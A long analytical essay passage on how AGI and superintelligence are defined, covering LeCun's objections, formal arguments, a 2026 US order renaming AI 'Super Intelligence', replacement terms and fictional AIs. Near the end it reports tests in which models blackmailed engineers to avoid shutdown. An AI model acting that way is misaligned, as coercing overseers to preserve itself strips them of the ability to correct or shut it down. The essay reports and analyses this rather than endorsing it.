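Many researchers treat AGI and superintelligence as separate stages. Genewein and colleagues, for example, place AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, well below a machine that far exceeds people at nearly everything. A system could therefore be an AGI without being superintelligent. An exact emulation of an ordinary adult, running at normal speed on the only computer big enough for it, would have that adult's abilities and no others, so it would not surpass doctors or lawyers in their fields.

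Others hold that an AGI would be superhuman from the start, because it would keep the advantages computers already have in speed, memory and copying. Gubrud made a similar argument in 1997. Uneven abilities strengthen the argument, because by the time a machine's weakest ability reached the human level, its other abilities would already be at or above it.

Not all of these advantages would make a machine superintelligent. Fast arithmetic and perfect recall put it ahead of people in some domains, but superintelligence requires being ahead in virtually all of them. Speed and copying can improve nearly every kind of work, but they depend on hardware. If a human-level machine needed a whole data centre to run at human speed, its owner would have the equivalent of one tireless worker. If the same data centre could run 10,000 copies at ten times human speed, the owner would have the thinking time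 of 100,000 people, and the copies might come close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Whether the first AGI is also a superintelligence may therefore depend on how much hardware it needs to run, which most definitions of AGI leave out.

"The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, who reports that the early AGI researchers fully expected machines to pass it because they saw no reason to think that humans were the pinnacle of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's score, for instance, does not mark where humans fall. But an arbitrary point can still matter to humans. A car works the same way just above the fastest sprinter's speed as just below it, yet above that speed nobody can catch it on foot. Goertzel's view also does not settle how long machines will take to get from roughly human abilities to vastly greater ones.

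Those who expect that period to be short usually rely on a version of Good's argument in which a machine doesn't have to be ultraintelligent to help design its successor. If it merely equals good human engineers, its owners can add thousands of copies to the team, so the next machine arrives sooner and is a better engineer. There is evidence that AI can speed up its own development. METR found in November 2026 that the pace at which models were improving inside Anthropic had roughly doubled since late 2025, mostly because of AI agents helping with research.

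The period could still be long, because Good's premises don't guarantee his conclusion. A machine that designs better machines than people do may not be able to design one much better than itself. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the next generation adds 10 points, and each later generation adds half as many points as the one before. The scores will keep rising but never reach 120. If each generation instead improves on the last by 10 per cent, the eighth new generation will pass 200. A doubling in the pace of research is compatible with either pattern. New models also require chips, electricity and experiments, which even a faster designer has to wait for.

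### When AGI comes to mean superintelligence

In ordinary use, "AGI" and "superintelligence" have begun to merge. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, or else are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Bach, one of the researchers who doubt that present machines are general, gave Musser a standard that no human could meet. The system he has in mind would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would be "learning much better than us and reasoning much better than us".

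This usage sets a much higher bar for AGI. A machine that outperformed 80 per cent of skilled adults at every task it was given would easily pass the Competent level in Levels of AGI, which requires the 50th percentile on most tasks. It would fail Bostrom's definition of superintelligence on every task, because one skilled adult in five could match or beat it at each one. Two people could agree on these results and still disagree about AGI, one saying it arrived some time ago and the other that it is still far off. Merging the two terms also leaves no common name for a machine of roughly human ability, which is what many people introduced the term AGI to describe.

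Some people have also raised the bar for superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning about superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". "1000x smarter" has no definite meaning, because there is no scale of intelligence on which such a multiple would make sense, as there is for speed, where anyone can time two systems on the same task. Wang's "every field" also drops the exceptions that Bostrom allowed.

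### Superhuman in mathematics but not in everything

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had long failed to settle, doing better on those problems than any human had. That September, Goertzel had told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The proofs went beyond what he had seen in that model, because they were not work that people already knew how to do.

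These results are superhuman in only one domain, however, while superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains. AI can surpass every mathematician on a famous problem, yet Epoch AI's tests on its own jobs showed that it can still fall short of a competent colleague on a short research report. Even within mathematics, the work includes deciding which questions are worth asking and explaining the answers to others, as well as proving conjectures.

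Chess engines had shown the same thing on a smaller scale, but they could not attempt a research report, whereas current models can attempt one and do parts of it well. The proofs are good evidence that AI can pass the best human performance in a field that people consider intellectually demanding. They don't establish how many other fields will follow, or how soon.

### The order to call all AI "Super Intelligence"

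While people in the industry were using "AGI" for increasingly powerful systems, the US government gave "superintelligence" a much weaker meaning. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that President Donald Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025 and had tried out "supreme intelligence" that December. He announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that makes it the official name for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social network, in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior".

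Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and must "not acknowledge" the older term. They don't have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and the order doesn't change the wording of statutes. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort to change the narrative about AI.

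The order's reason applies only to the most advanced systems, whose capabilities, it states, "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". Its definition, however, covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives set by people. A program that learns a viewer's habits and suggests the next film is narrow AI, but it fits this description, so it now also counts as Super Intelligence under the order.

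Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, before the order, that the name was already a term of art. Anyone who uses it now has to make clear which meaning they intend. The claim that American companies have built super intelligence is trivially true in the order's sense and false in Bostrom's. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called in December for a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would prohibit a kind of machine that does not yet exist if the term is used in Bostrom's sense, but it would prohibit spam filters if the term is used in the order's sense. The industry usually writes the term as one word and the government as two capitalised words, but the two sound the same in speech.

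Thorne (2026), in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, quotes an answer from ChatGPT describing a further problem: the new name can make a prediction sound like a description of the present. A reader who learns that an agency uses Super Intelligence to sort applications could reasonably assume that the software is better at the job than any official, but the name is not evidence of that.

So far the new meaning has spread unevenly. Hendrix reports that Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, and that Mark Zuckerberg used the term on an earnings call. Giella found that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed from one of its offices still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

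The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at 28 November. Congress would have to adopt any such definition, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, doubts that it will accept the new name for AI in general. He would reserve "SI" for the most advanced language models that have met, or nearly met, "the high bar of super intelligence". That is much closer to Bostrom's meaning, although it would include some models that have not quite reached superintelligence.

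## The case for dropping the term

Some people who know these disputes well want to drop the term AGI, for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award and long led AI research at Meta, holds that no intelligence is general, so the term describes nothing. Others object to AGI as a research goal, however it is defined. Still others think the term mainly helps companies sell things, or that nothing would change at the moment AGI was reached.

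### Whether any intelligence is general

LeCun has objected to the term for years. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as willing to speak of rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but not of AGI. In December 2025 he called the concept "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that human intelligence seems general only to humans. People are bad at chess, for instance, because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through them.

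LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and people's intelligence feels general to them because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

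If an AGI must handle every computable task, nobody can build one with finite resources. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition for this reason. If an AGI need only handle the tasks that people can do, or that people pay for, it is not general, which contradicts its name. They therefore also reject the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues.

The dilemma only works if "general" means "universal", as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, pointed out in reply to LeCun. The two words have different meanings in ordinary English. A general store does not sell everything, and a general practitioner refers some patients to surgeons. A child who learns chess and can then learn draughts is more general than a chess engine, even though neither can navigate by echo as a bat does.

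Hassabis also argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so in theory it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. Both points apply to computers as well as people. A laptop with unlimited memory would be general in Hassabis's sense, but no real machine can represent more than a tiny fraction of all possible functions either. For example, a hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. Nearly every rule for sorting those sets into two groups has so little pattern that writing it down would take about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store.

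Hassabis was more persuasive when he observed that people invented chess, science and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The ability to learn so far beyond the circumstances in which it evolved deserves a name, even if it has limits. One can also accept LeCun's premise and still keep the term "AGI". *Human ≠ AGI* reserves it for a machine that could learn things no human can, and uses "human-level AI" for a machine limited to human abilities.

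Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Like Chollet's definition, this definition emphasizes learning over stored skill, but it does not use human performance as the benchmark for progress. However, "any task humans can do" still refers to the range of human abilities, which they had just rejected as a standard. They also leave "useful" undefined. Measuring learning speed requires a list of tasks, because one system may be quicker at learning board games and another at learning to calm an angry customer. Without such a list, the new term does not meet their requirement that progress be measurable.

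They also recommend building specialists, arguing that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. This is engineering advice, and a term for broad systems is useful even to people who think building them is a mistake. The 2026 results also count against a strong version of the advice, since GPT-6 Astra did extremely well at both very hard mathematics and unfamiliar games. But those results don't show whether a specialist that cost the same would have done even better.

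### What the formal argument establishes

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to show mathematically that one-sentence definitions fail. "Human-level" leaves open which humans and which tasks. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible, because some problems have no general method of solution, and if we restrict the problems, the restriction carries all the content. "Able to learn anything" runs into the No Free Lunch theorems. Majumdar therefore defines AGI as a relation between a system, a family of tasks, the frequency of each task, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. Several conclusions follow in the paper, but only the first holds as stated:

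- *The verdict depends on the mix of tasks.* This is correct, and the proof is short. Take one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. It passes if the mix contains only the first, and fails if the mix contains only the second.
- *An arbitrarily small change in the mix can reverse the verdict.* This is true only of a system already at the limit. Suppose an AGI may fail at 5 per cent of tasks and a machine fails at 3 per cent. If a share *s* of the mix is replaced by tasks it fails, its failure rate becomes 0.03 × (1 − *s*) + *s*, which exceeds 0.05 only when *s* is more than about 2.1 per cent.
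- *No system is robust if some change of wording or conditions makes it worse at any of its tasks.* Majumdar's own definition allows a certain share of such failures, and the proof overlooks that allowance. If 1 per cent of tasks go worse and the definition allows 5 per cent, the system still passes.
- *No procedure can certify that a system is an AGI.* Majumdar relies here on Rice's theorem, under which no single program can correctly judge the behaviour of every possible program. But an examiner has to judge only one system, and the resource budget guarantees that each trial ends. The examiner can run the system on a sample of tasks and estimate how often it fails.

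Anyone who calls a machine an AGI should specify the tasks, the pass mark and the resources they have in mind. That is a reason to complete the definition, but it doesn't make the term meaningless. The word "heavy" is also meaningful, even though what counts as heavy differs between suitcases and ships.

### AGI as a goal for research

Even a precise definition could be a bad thing to aim at. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

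1. *Illusion of consensus.* People share a word and assume that they share a goal.
2. *Supercharging bad science.* When a goal is vague, researchers can fit almost any result to it afterwards. They can present an exploratory finding as a confirmed hypothesis, or a piece of engineering as a scientific discovery.
3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* A definition looks purely technical although it contains judgements about which abilities matter. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of their examples.
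4. *Goal lottery.* Money, fashion or luck selects the goal. They cite OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work and the pursuit of top benchmark scores, and they doubt that even Chollet's ARC puzzles escape the problem.
5. *Generality debt.* Developers promise a system that will do everything and so put off deciding what it is for. "Generality" itself can mean a variety of tasks, of data or of goals, or success on material the system has not seen before.
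6. *Normalised exclusion.* Few people outside a handful of rich companies help to choose the goal, including the people whom the systems will affect and the experts whose work they are supposed to take over.

They propose setting specific goals, pursuing many goals in many ways, and having a wider group of people choose the goals. Computing power, for example, could be spread more evenly among different lines of research.

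The third trap is easy to confirm from the definitions, because giving mathematics the same weight as memory storage, or weighting jobs by their wages, is a judgement about what matters. The evidence that AGI aggravates the other traps is weaker. Researchers also chase benchmark scores in image recognition, which doesn't depend on the idea of AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that does not.

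In response to the objection that better definitions would solve these problems, they concede that Morris and colleagues avoid the first trap, the illusion of consensus, by setting out the disagreements openly. They still prefer to give up AGI as a goal, partly because people want it to be a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and partly because the words "intelligence" and "general" would attract hype however carefully researchers defined them. If the field does want one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better reason for doing research than AGI, but people disagree at least as much about what benefits human beings, so this goal could also produce an illusion of consensus.

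Their argument is also more about AGI as a goal than about the term. A researcher who no longer pursues AGI still needs a name for what several large companies say they are building.

### A marketing term, or an event that never comes

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. The people who gain most from the term have also expressed doubts about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very sloppy term" in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, and noted that some people would apply it to each of OpenAI's five levels. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he called it "not a super-useful term" that summer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also dislikes the term and has written about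 "powerful AI" instead.

Dropping the word can serve a company too. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman's doubts were a way to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Companies can benefit from either keeping or dropping the word, so their interests don't settle whether it is useful. James Watt promoted "horsepower" to sell steam engines, but engineers turned it into an exact unit.

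The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more substantial objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI as Normal Technology. The atomic bomb was a proper milestone for the Manhattan Project, they argue, because nobody could miss the explosion and it had immediate effects. They don't expect AGI to be as obvious or to have such immediate effects. Electricity and computing took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

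They think every kind of definition fails to provide a milestone:

- If AGI means having a certain effect on the world, people can recognise it only afterwards. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients.
- If it means having humanlike processes inside, nobody knows how to observe them.
- If it means passing certain tests, developers will build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

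In The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Altman similarly guesses that AGI will arrive sooner than most people expect and "matter much less", and that superintelligence will come long after it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection is too strong. Nilsson's employment test depends on whether people *could* automate a job, and Epoch AI's trials on its own work show that researchers can learn a good deal about that before anyone replaces an employee. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that AI which improves itself without limit might bring sudden changes, but they reply that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, since a machine could have either without the other. They are right, and this is a good reason to watch for self-improvement separately.

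But someone who doubts that there will be an "AGI moment" may still want a word for what exists after a gradual change. Doctors, for example, have reason to use the term "middle-aged" even though nobody becomes middle-aged on a particular day. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself foresees AI to which chief executives could delegate most of their big decisions, and argues that such systems would be AGI or close to it.

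### Whether AGI is an essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested" concepts, such as art and democracy. Competent users go on disagreeing about how to apply them, and evidence cannot end the disagreement, because applying the word both describes a thing and evaluates it. If AGI belongs to this class, no future machine will settle what it means. It meets some of Gallie's conditions better than others:

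- *The concept credits something with an achievement.* AGI does, and even people who fear it regard it as a feat.
- *The achievement has several parts, which people can weigh differently.* Breadth, skill and speed of learning are such parts.
- *The concept is open to revision as circumstances change.* Language models, for example, made people decide whether breadth without lasting memory counts.
- *Rival users know that others disagree, and defend their own use against them.* Researchers do. But if Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right about the illusion of consensus, many other people do not.
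- *The rivals all look back to an accepted original example.* AGI has no machine that everyone accepts as an example. The human mind is the obvious substitute, but LeCun denies that it is general and Wang rejects it as the standard.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves the last condition undecided and relies only on the prediction that more evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute by itself.

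Another test is to drop the term and give each meaning its own name. People who disagree about whether a country is a democracy would still have plenty to argue about, because each side wants the country to live up to its own ideal. But if one person uses AGI to mean a full score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and another uses it to mean the ability to do most paid jobs, they might find that they agree about every existing machine. Any remaining disagreement would probably be about which machine is worth building. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) attributes the lack of consensus to conflicting values of this kind, and warns that people mistake political and social questions for technical ones.

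The term AGI is therefore contested, but probably not "essentially contested" in Gallie's full sense. Even if it were, that would be no reason to abandon it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite an argument that disagreement about "privacy" is desirable because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

### A vague destination

The best way to defend the term is to accept that it is vague. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared talking about AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The region has no exact edge, but a driver leaving Chicago knows to go west. Oakland and San Jose are different places, but the route to both is the same for most of the way, so the driver doesn't need to choose between them until arriving.

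In 2002 a chess engine was nowhere near AGI by any of the main definitions, so researchers could use the term to reject narrow work without agreeing on a finish line. The policy researcher Helen Toner gives a similar account of the term's early use, but argues in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026) that it no longer works. She compares AGI to a cloud that looks like a single object from a distance, and says we are now inside it. If AI had improved evenly, a machine might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, AI has met some definitions and is far from meeting others. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in one sense but well below human level in most ways.

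*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and treats the disagreement as a sign that AGI is close, just as "Let's go to New York" loses its meaning in Times Square. One commenter replied that people also disagree about what the second coming will look like. The reply is fair, because disagreement alone doesn't show how close AGI is. Gubrud's definition already conflicted with Goertzel and Pennachin's when no machine came near meeting either.

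Irving's comparison is therefore a better defense of the word for people who are still far from AGI than for anyone who has to judge the systems of late 2026. But people who live in the Bay Area still use its name when they say that they work there or that rents there are high, and they give a street address when someone has to find them. "AGI" can likewise remain the name of a subject, or of a rough region of ability, as long as nobody relies on it to decide whether a particular machine qualifies.

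### What the replacements gain and lose

Toner recommends choosing a replacement based on what one means. In Toner's view, people who expect a sudden change should name its cause, such as AI that fully automates AI research, adapts as well as humans do, or no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. People who mean only that AI has a long way to go can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence".

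| Replacement | What it makes clearer | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Amodei lists abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and actions, such as ordering materials | Without his list the phrase is vaguer than "AGI"; the list mixes what a system can do with what people allow it to do |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Learning matters more than stored skill | Which tasks count as useful |
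| General-purpose AI | Describes broad systems without implying human ability | How well the system must perform |
| Transformative AI | The consequences are the point | Whether it has arrived, until the consequences begin |
| Superintelligence | The system is far beyond people | Which meaning the speaker intends, now that the US government uses the name for all AI |
| Fully automated AI research | A specific ability with a specific possible consequence, faster progress in AI | How much human involvement "fully" permits |

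The narrower terms are better for planning. A government worried about runaway progress in AI can track how much AI research is automated without first deciding whether the machines understand novels. But no single milestone covers everything that "AGI" does. A machine might automate AI research and still be unable to run a nursery, so reporting only that milestone would leave out much of what people want to know when they ask about AGI. Dropping the term would also make it harder to connect new work with decades of earlier research and debate.

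The replacement terms have unclear boundaries too. If machines run every experiment but a person still picks the research questions, people will disagree about whether research is fully automated. "As adaptable as humans" raises the question of which humans and which tasks. But a dispute about who picks the questions in one laboratory is much easier to settle than a dispute about intelligence as a whole.

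## Whether AGI must be a humanlike mind

Most definitions of AGI concern what a machine can do, but many people also expect such a machine to have a point of view and wishes of its own. The best-known portrayals of such machines come from fiction and combine features that a real machine might have separately.

### General machines in fiction

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), plays chess, talks with the astronauts and reads their lips. It also kills most of them. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (2024) calls its motives ambiguous. Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023) recalls that HAL shocked audiences by calmly refusing an order with the words "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that." Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is a military network that tries to exterminate humanity. Commander Data,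 in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is a harmless android officer who would like to be more human. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* called this the Pinocchio story.

Each of these characters has broad competence, awareness, its own aims, and a single self that lasts from day to day. Most also have a body, though HAL's is a ship and Skynet's is an army of machines.

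Other fictional machines have only some of these features. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 AIs that a panel of science-fiction critics and writers chose from works published between 1912 and 2019. The researchers rated each AI's features from 0 to 1 and sorted the AIs statistically into four groups. The table gives the average ratings.

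| Group | Example | AIs | Generality | Consciousness | Physical presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Astro Boy | 46 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Buddy | HAL 9000 | 26 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Infrastructure | Skynet | 25 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Machine | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 18 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the generality of HAL's group as 0.24, but either figure is low. Three of the four groups score above 0.8 for consciousness, while only Skynet's group scores above 0.5 for generality, so consciousness is more common than generality in these stories. Language models, by contrast, have acquired generality without any agreed sign of consciousness. The sample does not represent the fictional AIs most people have seen, however, because the panel looked for influential or unusual works, and 93 of the 115 AIs first appeared in novels.

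### How stories affect expectations

In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She thinks people who try to imagine a powerful AI tend to picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul".

The evidence that films give people their *beliefs* about AI is weaker. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Asked to describe AI in one word, 36.7 per cent thought of robots or androids. But only 87 thought that AI could feel emotion and 228 that it could take over the world, compared with 624 who thought it could replace human jobs. Those who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely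 than others to expect a takeover.

Whether people found the portrayals realistic made more difference. Among respondents with a definite opinion, 42 per cent of those who found them realistic could imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, compared with 15 per cent of those who did not. The figures for imagining an AI takeover of the world were much closer, at 24 and 19 per cent. These are correlations, and the causation could run in either direction. Someone who already hopes for a robot companion may be more inclined to find a film about one realistic.

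*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 815 people read passages about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without humanlike language. The difference in wording had no substantial effect on readers' views. A separate text about the dangers of AI did change views, so the method could detect an effect. But one short passage is a much smaller influence than a lifetime of films, so the result doesn't show that films have had no effect.

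### Consciousness and the Chinese Room

None of the main definitions of AGI requires consciousness, and Gubrud's definition and *Levels of AGI* explicitly leave it out. John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the best-known argument about whether a computer program could produce a conscious or understanding mind. Searle used it to argue against the thesis he called strong AI.

Searle argued that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, an English speaker who can't read Chinese is shut in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He matches the shapes, follows the rules and pushes back other shapes, which are excellent answers. Everyone outside thinks someone in the room understands Chinese, but he has no idea what any of it means. Searle argued that a computer running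 the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

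Defenders of the "Systems Reply" say that the man is only one part, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The "Virtual Mind Reply" goes further, suggesting that the program might create a mind distinct from that of the man who runs it. The philosopher David Cole imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers reveal different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. Neither set of beliefs belongs to Searle, so his ignorance of the languages isn't evidence about whether either speaker understands. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a person's calculations could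 produce an understanding that the person isn't conscious of. Still, Cole's example shows that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the program, though it doesn't prove that the program understands anything.

Searle concedes at the start that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Even if he is right, a machine without understanding could pass every test and do every job, and it would be an AGI under any definition based on capability. Such definitions leave open whether the machine is conscious. Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he regarded the brain as one. But he held that a computer could at best simulate the biological processes responsible for thought, so he would have denied that a brain emulation had a mind merely because it ran the right program.

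No behavioural test could settle this for someone who agrees with Searle, because his imagined room passes them all. An accepted theory of consciousness might settle it, but *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that experts may never agree on one view, and that it is unclear whether the relevant experts are philosophers, neuroscientists or AI scientists. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) adds that even strong expert agreement might not influence the public unless someone communicated it clearly.

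If AGI had to be conscious, people might never be able to tell whether it had arrived, which is a good practical reason to keep consciousness out of the definition. Whether a machine or a mouse can suffer matters a great deal for how people should treat it, but the capacity to suffer does not give either one general intelligence.

### Autonomy and aims

"Autonomy" can mean working without supervision or having aims of one's own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect several definitions of an agent that differ on this point. In one from 1997, an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while in one from 1999, agents act to meet "their design objectives". A delivery robot that plans its route without help satisfies the 1999 definition, but only something like HAL clearly has its own agenda. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have humanlike beliefs or desires. They note that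 a robot can cross a room and do complex work there without humanlike beliefs about it.

OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems", which most naturally means systems that work unsupervised. The phrase "autonomous self-control" in Goertzel and Pennachin's preface may or may not mean the same thing.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks that general intelligence doesn't require a single autonomous agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative. A service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in a bounded time, as Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* explains. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and would have no reason to plan for next week.

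The generality comes from services that develop other services. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres:

1. One service interprets the request and asks the staff about anything unclear.
2. Another proposes designs, and a rival service looks for faults in them.
3. Other services build the chosen design and test it.
4. Once the software is in use, further services monitor it, collect complaints and prepare improvements.

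If the hospital later needs something that no existing service can do, it can use the same process to get it. Drexler's model therefore differs from the "big switch statement" that worried Adams and colleagues, which only chooses among programs that have already been written. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that the C in "CAIS", for "comprehensive", serves the same purpose as the G in "AGI". He avoided the term AGI because people who use it usually mean an agent.

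Drexler traces their assumption to biology. Minds evolved to guide organisms through life, so people imagine that any advanced AI must fill the same "mind-shaped slot". Kanta Dihal, who teaches at the University of Cambridge, sees a conflict here, because the qualities machines would need to fulfil people's hopes would also let them choose not to. Drexler's translator avoids this conflict because it can be superb at its work without being able to want anything else, but a machine that people hoped would love them might not avoid it.

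Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a single agent, that agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally, and that people will want some systems that plan and act in the world. Developers have since built many such systems by putting language models in harnesses. A model on its own is close to one of Drexler's services, since it takes in text and returns text, and the early models already had great breadth in that form. This supports his view that generality does not depend on agency, but it doesn't show that a collection of services could manage a year-long project as well as one agent that keeps track of the whole.

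*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recalls tests in which models from several companies faced invented ethical dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. This seems to support the fictional picture, in which general ability brings a will to survive. But Anthropic now attributes its own model's blackmail mainly to training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). If so, the model learned the behaviour partly from stories like HAL's, and the blackmail is poor evidence that intelligence requires a will to survive.

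Researchers can measure how long a system works without help, but it is much harder to say what would count as an aim of its own. People's aims come from evolution and upbringing, so anyone who requires an AGI to have its own aims needs to explain why a person's aims qualify and aims that come from training do not.

### A body

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. *Levels of AGI* and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leave physical work out, whereas the coffee test and many of the jobs on Nilsson's list require a robot. The choice between them depends on what one wants the machine for. A paralysed person can still be a brilliant physicist, so it would be odd to make physical skill a condition of intelligence. The public seems to agree. Only 16.3 per cent of the Americans whom Nader and colleagues surveyed thought of AI as embodied, while 51.2 per cent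 said it depended on the context.

Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that a machine needs a body to understand. In their "Robot Reply" to Searle, they accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means. They argue that people know because they have seen, cooked and eaten hamburgers, and that a computer with cameras, wheels and arms could learn as a child does to connect the word with the thing. Searle answered that the man in his Chinese room would receive the camera's signals as more symbols he couldn't read.

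Language models are evidence against the claim that a machine needs its own body to talk sensibly about the physical world. A model can explain why a hamburger fell apart although it has never held one. But the people who wrote its training text had held hamburgers, so the model may be using what they learned with their hands. Drexler thinks general intelligence doesn't require a humanlike agent, but he would be surprised if a machine could gain humanlike practical skills without humanlike learning in the world.

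Researchers could test part of this by training two similar systems, giving only one experience with a robot, and asking both about physical situations unlike any described in their training text. If the robot experience made no difference, it would be hard to maintain that such reasoning needs a body. Someone could still insist that neither system knew what its words meant, but that would no longer be a claim about what the systems could do.

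### A lasting self

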